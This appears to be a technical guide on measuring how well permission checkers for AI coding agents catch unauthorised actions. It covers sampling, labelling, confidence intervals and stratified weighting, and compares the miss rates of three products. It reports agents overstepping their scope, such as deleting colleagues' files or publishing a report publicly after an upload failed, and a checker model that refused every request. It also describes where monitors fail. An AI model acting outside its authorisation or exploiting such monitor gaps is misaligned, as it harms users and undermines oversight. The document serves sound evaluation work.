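Substituting the second equation into the third gives s = 0.5r + 0.2s, so s = 0.625r. The first equation then becomes r = 1 + 0.8125r, which gives r = 5.33, s = 3.33 and e = 2.27. An average session has about 10.9 calls. As a check, each shell call has a 0.3 chance of ending the session, and 3.33 × 0.3 = 1, so every session ends exactly once.

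If only the shell calls reach the checker and its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, the firm should expect one false alarm in every 75 sessions. This estimate depends a good deal on the chance of ending. If that chance were 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the chance of a further read rose by 0.1, the average session would have 16.4 calls, 50% more. Five would be shell calls, so the firm would expect one false alarm in every 50 sessions.

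A chain like this one produces far too few very long sessions. Its median session has 8 calls and its 99th percentile is 44, between five and six times the median. In *TraceLab*, the 99th percentile is 57 times the median. Raising the average length doesn't solve the problem. If a chain had *TraceLab*'s mean of 101 calls and a constant chance of ending after each call, fewer than one session in a million would reach 1,438 calls, compared with about one in a hundred in *TraceLab*.

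A quick question about a file has little in common with an overnight migration, so the firm could estimate a separate chain for each kind of session. Alternatively, it could choose the length of a session first and then fill it with calls. Arya and colleagues did something like this, drawing session lengths from a mixture of two or more long-tailed distributions.

### Permission given many calls ago

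The assumption that only the current call matters is a much bigger problem for testing a checker. Suppose one user writes "fix the bug and push it when the tests pass", and another writes "fix the bug, but don't push anything until I've looked at it". Both agents push 40 calls later, immediately after a commit. The chain models both pushes the same way, although only the second is dangerous.

A chain that ignores the user's instructions can badly distort the base rate of unauthorised actions in artificial data. Suppose half of the firm's commits happen in sessions where the user has allowed a push and half where the user has forbidden it. The agent pushes after 40% of commits when pushing is allowed and after 1% when it is forbidden, so 1 in 41 real pushes (2.4%) is unauthorised. A chain estimated from all the sessions together would put a push after 20.5% of commits, whatever the user wrote.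 If the firm attached users' real requests to sessions generated this way, the total number of pushes would be correct, but half of them would be unauthorised, about twenty times the real share.

A longer memory doesn't solve the problem, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. The eight operations on the firm's list allow 8¹⁰, or about a billion, sequences of ten calls. The firm records 300,000 calls a month, so it would never see most of these sequences, and even ten calls wouldn't reach back to the user's request.

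Making permission part of the state works better. The chain would have one state for a commit when the user has allowed a push and another for a commit when the user has forbidden it. It would move between them when the user writes something new. This solves the problem in the example, but permission often covers only one target. A user who asks the agent to delete last year's exports hasn't authorised it to delete this year's. A chain that recorded every target a user might name would be as complicated as the sessions themselves.

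Even in server design, where the questions are simpler, predicting each step only from the one before it leaves out useful information. Arya and colleagues sorted the models that their research agent used into four classes and could predict the next class from the current one about 88% of the time. But the share of stored context that the main class could reuse depended on how many calls to other classes had come in between. It was 92.5% when two calls to the main class came in a row, 45.1% with one call to another class in between, and 30.1% with three or more.

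The firm should therefore use Markov chains for modest jobs, such as finding which sequences of operations are common and noticing when test sessions have, say, too few shell commands after edits. For the test calls themselves, it should use recorded sessions with the users' messages intact.

### Features that matter to a checker

Most of these studies aim to make language models cheaper or faster to run, so they measure many things that a tester can ignore. *TraceLab* reports that the provider could reuse stored results for 95.7% of the text sent to the model. Such reuse greatly affects the cost of a session but not whether a push is authorised. Memory use and how fast a model writes don't affect authorisation either.

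A call's duration is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Calls of more than a minute made up only 4% of the calls in *TraceLab* but 85% of the total tool time. Many were probably builds and long test runs, whereas a command that deletes a folder can finish almost at once. A tester who concentrated on slow calls, as server designers do, could overlook harmful calls that finish quickly.

Failed calls deserve more attention because an agent whose command fails has to try something else. This is how Claude came to try publishing a report on a public site after an internal upload failed. Liu and colleagues found that reading and searching almost always worked in Copilot, while success rates for terminal commands, builds and one of the editing tools fell to roughly 73%. If the firm built its test set only from successful commands, it would leave out the situations in which agents improvise.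 It should keep the failed call and its error message in the record of whatever came next.

The workload also differs with how tasks start. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 35.8% of tasks started automatically rather than at a user's request. Shell commands made up 81.5% of the tool calls in these tasks, compared with 48.7% in tasks that users started. An automatic task may have no recent message from a user, so the checker has to rely on the instructions written when the task was set up. These tasks can also fill a log with near-copies of the same call. A job that runs every five minutes runs 8,640 times in a 30-day month, and the checker may well give the same verdict each time.

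*Compaction*, the replacement of a long history with a summary, also matters for oversight tests as well as server design. It happened in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions made 38.9% of all tool calls. In the median case, it removed 72.8% of the text. If the summary leaves out "don't push anything until I've looked at it", the agent may push without knowing about the instruction, and a checker that sees only the summary has no basis for flagging the push. The firm should therefore keep the original messages alongside the summary and record which of the two the checker received. A labeller needs the original to decide whether the push was dangerous, but the checker should get only what it would have had in real use, or the test will overstate its performance.

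Most pauses matter little to a checker, but long ones can make a permission out of date. In a trace of 35,037 production coding sessions, Chang and colleagues found that the median session was active for 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. If a user asks an agent one evening to delete a branch and the agent does so the next morning, a colleague may have added work to it in the meantime. The request and the command would be the same as if the agent had acted that evening, so a checker could detect the danger only from the time of the request and the recorded state of the branch.

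## Sampling and labelling ordinary actions

Suppose the invented firm wants to know how often a new version of its checker would block acceptable work. It can run the new version on a random sample of 10,000 calls from its log and review the calls the checker blocks. If the new version performs like the old one, it will block about 44 calls, of which 40 are acceptable, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Reviewers hardly need to look at the other 9,956 calls to estimate this rate, because only about one is likely to be dangerous. Even if the firm skipped the review and counted every block as a false alarm, its estimate would be 0.44%, only slightly too high.

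The reviewers should still see some approved calls mixed in with the blocked ones, and they should not see the checker's verdicts. If they knew the checker had blocked every call they were reviewing, they might look harder for a reason to agree with it.

### How much the result depends on chance

Another sample of the same size might contain 33 false alarms, or 47. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a proportion p observed in n calls, the limits of the Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927, are

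(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 40 blocks in 10,000 acceptable calls, it runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%. The firm should therefore expect somewhere between 880 and 1,630 false alarms a month, with 1,200 as the best single guess.

The miss rate is much less certain. Nine misses in 52 dangerous actions give an interval of about 9% to 30%, or between 14 and 45 misses a month at the firm. This interval is approximate, because the published rates may be averages over repeated runs. Anthropic reports that the first stage of its checker missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, which is 3.4 actions rather than a whole number.

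A more familiar formula, p ± z√[p(1 − p)/n], is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains. If the checker blocked none of 500 acceptable calls, this formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, which would wrongly imply that false alarms never happen. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.76%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds the Wilson method more dependable than the familiar formula in small tests of language models.

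For the version already in service, the firm can get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, because its log contains every verdict. The checker blocked 1,324 of the month's 300,000 calls, so the firm only has to find out how many of those were acceptable. If reviewers labelled a random 200 of the blocked calls and judged 181 acceptable, the false-alarm rate for that month would be between about 0.38% and 0.41%. Labelling 200 blocked calls takes far less work than searching through thousands of approved ones.

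### Calls from the same session

These intervals assume that the calls are independent, but calls from one long session, such as the overnight migration, are not. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics, rather than single patients, to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, the design effect:

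design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of sampled calls per session and r is the intracluster correlation, the share of variation that lies between sessions. If r is 0, the calls are independent. If r is 1, every call in a session gives the same result, so the session counts as one observation.

Richards and colleagues found an average of 45.6 calls per session. If calls within a session have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 44.6 × 0.05 = 3.23, so 10,000 calls give as much information as about 3,100 independent ones. The interval for the false-alarm rate then widens to between 0.23% and 0.69%.

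The true design effect is probably larger, because some sessions are far longer than others. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021), which deals with animals in herds, gives a formula for groups of unequal size: 1 + [(CV² + 1)m − 1]r. Here m is the average number of calls per session, and CV is the standard deviation of calls per session divided by m. If CV were 2, the design effect would be about 12, and the 10,000 calls would provide only as much information as about 810 independent calls.

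The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the firm would have to estimate its own. Rutterford and colleagues warn that such estimates are often very uncertain, and they don't recommend using r when the proportion is very small, as 0.4% is. The design effect is therefore best for deciding roughly how large a sample to draw. For the final result, the firm can use a bootstrap. It draws whole sessions at random from its sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the false-alarm rate. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

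Another option is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests whose questions come in related groups. On three tests of language models, the clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. The test with the factor of 3.05 was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

Running the checker repeatedly on the same calls doesn't give the firm new ones either. Miller shows that repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The average of 13 is steadier than any single run, but it is still based on 24 actions.

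### Sampling sessions first or calls directly

To estimate the base rate, reviewers also have to label calls that the checker approved, which soon takes a lot of reading time. If the firm samples calls directly, each call has the same chance of selection, but nearly every one comes from a different session, so reviewers have to read a new history for almost every call.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to read a session's history and two minutes to judge each call. In 200 hours, the reviewers could label 1,000 calls from separate sessions, or ten calls from each of 400 sessions, 4,000 in all. If the correlation between labels within a session is 0.05, the design effect for ten calls per session is 1.45, so the 4,000 calls give about as much precision as 2,760 independent ones, and sampling sessions first is clearly better. If the correlation is 0.5, they give only as much precision as about 730,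 and the firm should sample calls directly. The two methods are equally good when the correlation is one third.

If every session had the same chance of selection, a call in a 1,000-call session would be a hundred times less likely to enter the sample than a call in a ten-call session. The firm could correct for this with sampling weights, or it could make each session's chance of selection proportional to its length, which would give every call the same chance.

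### Who decides that a call was acceptable

The developer had asked only for more space on the shared drive when the agent tried to delete exports-2024. The developer might have approved the deletion without knowing that the finance team had changed the folder the day before. The finance team would have objected, and a security officer might have a rule against deleting anything without a backup, whoever owns it. All three could be right by their own standards, so a label means little unless the firm records who decided, what they knew and which policy they applied.

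A workable rule would be to label a call dangerous if the user's request, read together with the firm's written policy, didn't cover it. Reviewers would see the recorded state of the target and everything in the session up to the call, but nothing that happened afterwards. They could record the actual harm separately, because an unauthorised deletion is still unauthorised even if the folder turns out to be useless.

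User approval is the easiest label to collect because the log already contains it, but it is a poor guide to what the user had authorised. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these out-of-scope actions 96 times out of 238 (40.3%). Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and twelve let it read private messages. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

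Yan separates what the task authorised from what the person prefers. If a traveller is happy for the assistant to call the airport, one could argue that this approval is a form of permission and that the call wrongs nobody. But a permission checker decides without asking, so the firm needs to know whether the user had already authorised the action, which a later "yes" doesn't settle.

Approval can also reflect how people work rather than what they want. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue and their scrutiny varies with time pressure. Refusals are ambiguous, since the user may be rejecting one command or the agent's whole approach. Sometimes the user can't tell what a command does. *Don't Let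 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

Later corrections, such as restoring a deleted branch, come from people who have seen the result. They are useful for finding dangerous actions, and Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions partly from later flags. The absence of a correction is much less useful for showing that a call was acceptable, because the damage may have gone unnoticed. Nor does a correction always mean the action was unauthorised, since a developer may undo an authorised change that didn't work.

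### Reference answers, experts and model judges

An executable reference answer is a list of permitted changes that a program compares with what the agent did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such lists for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer, the list permits the reply but not a comment on the related internal ticket. The program always gives the same action the same label, and anyone can inspect the rule behind each label.

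People don't always accept those rules. Three annotators judged 106 of the changes without seeing the program's labels. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. The program had flagged the other six, which the annotators considered authorised. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority, and 75 of the 318 ratings overall were "unsure". The share of runs with an unauthorised change also depends on the written policy. It was 15.2% under the default rules and 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders counted.

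Reference answers work best when testers design the task, since somebody has to write the list of permitted changes. The firm can't write one for every request its developers type, but it could for scheduled jobs, which repeat the same task many times.

Experts can label unplanned requests, and they agree well if they have the policy and the evidence. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts, two where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. A refund might be allowed while a delegation is active, for example, but not after it is withdrawn. Three annotators with security experience worked independently and agreed on 186 of the 200 cases. For the other 14, the researchers took the majority label and then discussed the disagreement, which changed three labels.

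Agreement was lower in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), where three outside annotators labelled how each of eight factors in the context related to an agent's choice of tool or argument. They agreed 67.1% of the time with four possible labels and 85.4% when the researchers merged the labels into two. Much of the agreement on two labels could be due to chance, which is usually corrected for with kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the merged labels was 0.626, compared with 0.91 for Jing and colleagues' annotators. A kappa of 0.626 implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

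The firm should look at kappa as well as simple agreement, because nearly all of its calls are acceptable. Two reviewers who labelled everything acceptable without reading it would agree on every call.

A language model can label far more calls than experts can, but the firm has to check its labels against human ones. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model and a human annotator agreed on whether the agent had exceeded its authorisation in 97 of 100 cases. The Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is about 1% to 8%. In one disputed case, a user asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The annotator thought this went beyond the request, but the model classed the additions as harmless context. A model judge may also make the same mistakes as the checker, especially if both are versions of the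 same model, and the checker will then look better than it is.

### Why a 1% labelling error is too much

A 1% error rate is far too high for estimating a base rate of 1 in 2,000, though it would be excellent for most labelling work. Suppose a judge correctly labels 99% of both dangerous and acceptable calls. Among the firm's 300,000 calls, it finds about 148 of the 150 dangerous ones, but it also labels about 2,999 acceptable calls as dangerous. The apparent base rate is then 1.05%, which is 21 times the true rate, and 95% of the calls labelled dangerous are in fact acceptable.

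The measured miss rate becomes meaningless because a good checker approves nearly all of the 2,999 mislabelled calls, and each approval counts as a miss. If the judge and the checker make mistakes independently, a checker that misses 17% of dangerous calls will appear to miss about 96%. The measured false-alarm rate stays at 0.4% because so few dangerous calls are labelled acceptable. It would change if the judge tended to make the same mistakes as the checker. For example, if the judge agreed with the checker on ten of the 40 false alarms in the sample of 10,000, the measured rate would fall to 0.3%.

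There is a standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges. If the judge labels a share p of the calls dangerous, recognises a share s of dangerous calls and a share t of acceptable ones, the true base rate is

b = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With p = 0.01049 and s = t = 0.99, this gives the correct 0.05%. But the firm has to estimate s and t from calls that people have labelled, and small errors in t change the result greatly. If the firm estimated t at 0.991, the corrected base rate would be 0.15%, three times the true rate. If it estimated t at 0.989, the corrected rate would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when s + t − 1 is small. Here the judge is very good, with s + t − 1 at 0.98, but the correction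 still fails because dangerous calls are rare. To estimate t to within 0.01 percentage points, the firm would need people to label about 3.8 million acceptable calls, more than a year of its traffic.

A second review helps much more. If another reviewer with the same accuracy independently checks the 3,147 calls labelled dangerous, about 177 will keep that label, and 83% of those will be dangerous. The improvement will be smaller in practice because the same ambiguous requests are likely to mislead both reviewers. The firm could use a model for the first review if people then check every call it labels dangerous and a random sample of the rest.

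### Three permission checkers and their unstated rules

Yang and colleagues showed in November 2026 how much a checker's miss rate can depend on rules it never receives. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the 128 AmPermBench tasks and on 244 cases with planted instructions, for a total of 1,116 runs. They labelled the AmPermBench actions using the benchmark's lists of permitted targets, then resubmitted the recorded actions, without running them, to see what would change the checkers' decisions.

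| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved in the original runs | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked in the original runs | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Miss rate on resubmission, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Miss rate on resubmission, rules stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate on resubmission, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
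| False-alarm rate on resubmission, rules stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The original miss rates don't rank the products fairly, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, and the other two blocked a slightly larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones.

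The main reason appears to be that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules stated in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete somebody else's files, and the checker approved. Without the ownership rule, a checker has no good basis for approving deletions of the user's own files while blocking deletions of other people's.

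When the researchers added one sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. (The abstract gives this range for the 132 actions, but the detailed results count all 143.) The checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions, although for Codex that change could be due to chance. If they had simply become more cautious, they would have blocked more of these actions.

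Switching to stronger models from the same companies worked less well. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. The product treats a refusal as a block, and false alarms on the cases with planted instructions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. Jing and colleagues found a similar problem with reviewing models that returned unreadable answers, so the firm should count blocks without a usable decision separately from blocks the reviewing model decided on.

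Yang and colleagues also used a common procedure to test nine models on the same 143 out-of-scope actions. With the original requests, the combined miss rate was 58%, or 62% when the models could read tool outputs. With the rules stated, it was 9% without tool outputs and 2% with them. Tool outputs can show who owns a file, but this helps only if the checker also knows that ownership matters.

The labels are appropriate for estimating harm, because a colleague's files are gone whether or not anyone had stated the rule. They are much too harsh as a test of the checker's judgement, because an expert who read the same material couldn't have reproduced most of them. A very cautious checker could block whenever the scope was unclear, but it would then stop even more authorised work.

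The checkers still made mistakes. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

Real users are unlikely to write such complete rules. The researchers took theirs from the reference answers and didn't test partial or mistaken ones. Vague requests also affect the agents themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on deliberately underspecified operations work, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on each product with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs, so the researchers had no dangerous actions on which to measure a miss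 rate.

The firm should therefore give each call two labels: whether it broke any of the firm's rules, and whether the checker had enough information to know. It should also let reviewers answer "unclear". If they judge 30 of the 44 blocked calls in the sample acceptable, four dangerous and ten unclear, the false-alarm rate is between 0.30% and 0.40%, before allowing for sampling error. If most of the unclear calls depend on the same question, such as whether agents may delete a colleague's temporary files, the firm can write a rule that answers it, give the rule to the checker and have the reviewers label those calls again.

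## Oversampling dangerous actions and weighting the results

The firm would learn very little about the checker's miss rate from a random sample of 10,000 calls, even if reviewers spent more than 300 hours on it, because only about five of the calls would be dangerous. If the checker caught all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a checker that misses 45% of dangerous calls catches five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The firm would have to label about 104,000 calls to collect 52 dangerous ones, as many as Anthropic had.

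Oversampling avoids most of this work. The firm labels a larger share of the calls that are likely to be dangerous than of other calls, records both shares, and uses them to correct the results.

### Samples with no dangerous calls

A smaller sample may contain no dangerous calls. If the true rate of dangerous calls is p, the chance that none of n independent calls is dangerous is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. If something never happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

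If the firm labelled 1,000 random calls and found none dangerous, the upper limit would be 0.3%, or 900 dangerous calls a month, six times the true number. By the same rule, a good checker would have to catch 60 out of 60 dangerous calls to show that its miss rate is below 5%. A random sample would need about 120,000 calls to include 60 dangerous ones.

The upper limit can mislead when it is used as an estimate in a further calculation. Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 deletions and found 20 dangerous, a rate of 2%. They have labelled only 30 calls that grant access rights and found none dangerous, so the upper limit there is 10%. If the firm compared these two figures to decide which operation to prohibit, it would prohibit granting access rights, even though reviewers had found no dangerous calls of that type.

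*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation instead and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The analyst states in advance which rates are plausible (the prior), then revises this using the data. Priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 30 acceptable calls, two common ones give average rates of 3.1% and 1.6%. If the firm had older records that suggested a rate of one in 1,000, and gave them the weight of 1,000 calls, the answer would be about 0.1%. The older records would then determine nearly the whole result, so the firm should publish those records with the result.

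### Three strata and their weights

In *stratified sampling*, the firm divides its calls into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Like the firm's list of operations, the strata can't depend on the labels. Here is one way to form them from that list:

- Stratum A has 6,000 calls. Half are the changes and deletions outside the project, and the rest are the pushes, package installations, commits and outside requests that a model scored as riskiest.
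- Stratum B has the other 84,000 pushes, installations, commits and outside requests.
- Stratum C has the 210,000 test runs and folder listings.

The reviewers label 4,000 calls from stratum A, 4,000 from B and 2,000 from C. Each labelled call's sampling weight is the number of real calls it stands for, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number of calls labelled in that stratum.

| Stratum | Calls | Dangerous calls (unknown to the firm) | Calls labelled | Weight | Dangerous calls found | Of these, missed by the checker |
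|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 120 | 4,000 | 1.5 | 80 | 12 |
| B | 84,000 | 25 | 4,000 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 210,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300,000 | 150 | 10,000 | | 81 | 13 |

For the same amount of labelling, the firm has found 81 dangerous calls instead of about five. The raw miss rate is 13/81, or 16%. But 99% of the dangerous calls found came from A, which contains only 80% of all dangerous calls, so the raw rate overweights A.

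The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, published in 1952, corrects for this. If call i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and yᵢ is the quantity of interest (here 1 if the call was dangerous and 0 if not), the estimated total is

total = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled calls, and 1/πᵢ is the sampling weight. A call from C has a 1 in 105 chance of selection and counts as 105 calls when selected, so on average it counts as one. This works for any sampling method, provided the firm knows every πᵢ and none is zero.

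The estimated number of dangerous calls is 80 × 1.5 + 1 × 21 = 141, and the estimated number of misses is 12 × 1.5 + 1 × 21 = 39. The weighted miss rate is 39/141, or 28%.

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates this with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, for a total of 42. A surveyor draws two farms with unequal probabilities, possibly the same one twice. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate has an expected value of exactly 42, but it ranges from 17 to 55 depending on the draw.

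The firm's weighted estimate of 28% may well be poor too. Suppose the checker really misses 15% of dangerous calls in A and 25% in B and C, or 17% overall. The raw figure of 16% then happens to be closer to the truth. But with many more labels in the same proportions, the raw rate would settle near 15%, while the weighted rate would approach 17%. If the checker missed most of the dangerous calls in B and C, the raw rate would still be close to 15%, hiding a serious problem.

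### One call can change the result

The weighted rate depends heavily on the one dangerous call from B. If the checker had caught it, the estimate would have been 18/141, or 13%, instead of 28%. A dangerous call from C would have an even greater effect, because it would represent 105 calls.

| Dangerous calls found in C | Estimated dangerous calls | Estimated misses | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
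| None | 141 | 39 | 28% |
| One, caught by the checker | 246 | 39 | 16% |
| One, missed by the checker | 246 | 144 | 59% |

With five dangerous calls among 210,000, the sample of 2,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. If the firm repeated the exercise every month, it would see such a jump about once every 21 months. Mislabeling a safe call as dangerous would cause the same jump, so a second reviewer should check every call from C that the first one labels dangerous.

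A simple diagnostic shows how much information unequal weights leave. If the weights are wᵢ, the *effective sample size* is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for the 81 dangerous calls is 141²/621, or 32, so they are worth about as much as 32 equally weighted calls. If the firm found one more dangerous call from C, the effective sample size would fall to about five, because that single call would have 43% of the total weight. The 82 dangerous calls would then give the firm little more information than the random sample would have.

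Finding nothing in C doesn't show that C is safe. By the rule of three, its rate could be as high as 3/2,000, which would mean 315 dangerous calls a month, twice the figure for all of the firm's traffic. The 28% doesn't account for this possibility. The firm should print the counts for each stratum next to the weighted rate, so that readers can see how few dangerous calls the rate is based on.

### Where to spend the labels

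Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, gives a formula for dividing a fixed number of labels so that the estimate varies as little as possible from sample to sample. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to Ws, where W is its share of all calls and s is the standard deviation within it:

labels for stratum h = n × Wₕsₕ / Σ Ws

For a yes-or-no label, s is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of dangerous calls in the stratum. The products are 0.0028 for A, 0.0048 for B and 0.0034 for C, so the best way to divide 10,000 labels for estimating the number of dangerous calls is about 2,500 to A, 4,400 to B and 3,100 to C. C is so large that it gets nearly a third of the labels even though only one in 42,000 of its calls is dangerous.

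With this division, the standard error of the estimated number of dangerous calls is about 33. A simple random sample of the same size has a standard error of 67, as does a stratified sample that takes the same share of every stratum. The firm's own division (4,000, 4,000 and 2,000) is almost as accurate, with a standard error of about 35, and it yields about 80 dangerous calls from A instead of 51. The extra calls are useful because engineers can study them and fix their causes.

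Zuev notes two drawbacks of the formula. First, nobody knows s in advance. The firm could use last month's results, but it has to be careful with a stratum where it found nothing, such as C. It would calculate s as zero there, give C no labels, and never discover the mistake. Second, the best division for one quantity is seldom the best for another. This matters less here because the firm can estimate false alarms from the verdicts already in its log and spend nearly all of its labels on dangerous calls.

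*Importance sampling* is a more general method, in which every call can have its own chance of selection. If p(x) is the probability of action x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the analyst draws n actions from q and averages the results with weights:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(x) is 1 if the action has the property of interest, such as being dangerous and missed, and 0 otherwise. The strata are a simple case. A call in A is 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so p/q is 0.05. The ratio is 0.7 in B and 3.5 in C. The weights of 1.5, 21 and 105 are these ratios multiplied by 30, the number of real calls for each labelled one.

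Rare events need such methods because an ordinary random sample takes about 100/ε draws to estimate a probability ε with a standard error of a tenth of its value (Owen, *Monte Carlo*, 2018). Estimating the firm's base rate would therefore take 200,000 calls. Estimating the share of calls that are both dangerous and missed would take about 1.2 million, or four months of traffic.

Ideally, q would select only the calls that are dangerous and missed, but a tester who could do that would already know the answer. The firm has to guess where those calls are, and a bad guess makes the estimate unreliable. Owen gives the example of estimating the probability that a ten-task software project, which should take 15 days, takes more than 70. Quadrupling the average length of all ten tasks in the simulation produced plenty of long projects, but one simulated project had 43% of the weight, and the effective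 sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,500 and the estimated probability was 0.0032%.

A *defensive mixture* limits the damage from a bad guess. The tester draws a fixed share of the sample from ordinary use, so no action can be much rarer in the test than in reality. If the firm took half of its 10,000 labels at random from the whole month and the other half from A, no call could have a weight above 60. That limit is lower than C's weight of 105 but higher than B's 21, so the firm would be better protected against a surprise in C but less protected against one in B.

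The checker's records can improve the guess. If Anthropic's miss rates for overeager actions (6.6% for the first stage alone, 17% for the whole checker) hold at the firm, the first stage approves about 10 of the firm's 150 dangerous calls, and the second stage approves about 16 more that the first stage flagged. Only about 24,000 calls a month are flagged and then approved, so misses are about 18 times as common among them as among the 274,000 that the first stage approves. The flagged and then approved calls would therefore make a good stratum to oversample. The firm could also label all 1,324 blocked calls to count the dangerous calls that the checker caught, with no sampling error.

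When the firm replaces the checker, it can run the new version on the calls it has already labelled. The weights stay valid because they depend only on how the firm drew the sample. But the new version may miss different calls, including some with large weights, which could make the estimate less stable.

The firm may also want to label in rounds and use what it finds early on to decide where to look next. Owen warns against weighting the rounds by how accurate each one appears. A round that turns up no dangerous calls will show no variation and look perfectly accurate, so it would pull the combined estimate towards zero. Fixing each round's weight beforehand is safer.

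### Tests on vehicles and image classifiers

Engineers have tested the method most thoroughly on automated cars, which have the same problem of rare failures. An average driver in the United States would have to drive for 38 years to be in a police-reported crash and 6,877 years to be in a fatal one. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) began with 403,581 lane changes recorded on ordinary roads in Michigan. They fitted probability distributions to the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it and the time left before a collision. Then they shifted the distributions towards more dangerous lane changes, ran a simulated automated car through them, and weighted each crash by p/q.

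| Event | Simulated miles with oversampling | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 16.4 | 45,300 | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 4,020 | 47.1 million | 11,700 times |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 2,530 | 47.0 million | 18,600 times |

Both methods ran until the estimate was within 20% with 80% confidence. When Zhao and colleagues compared conflict rates directly, the accelerated tests converged to the same value as the ordinary simulation.

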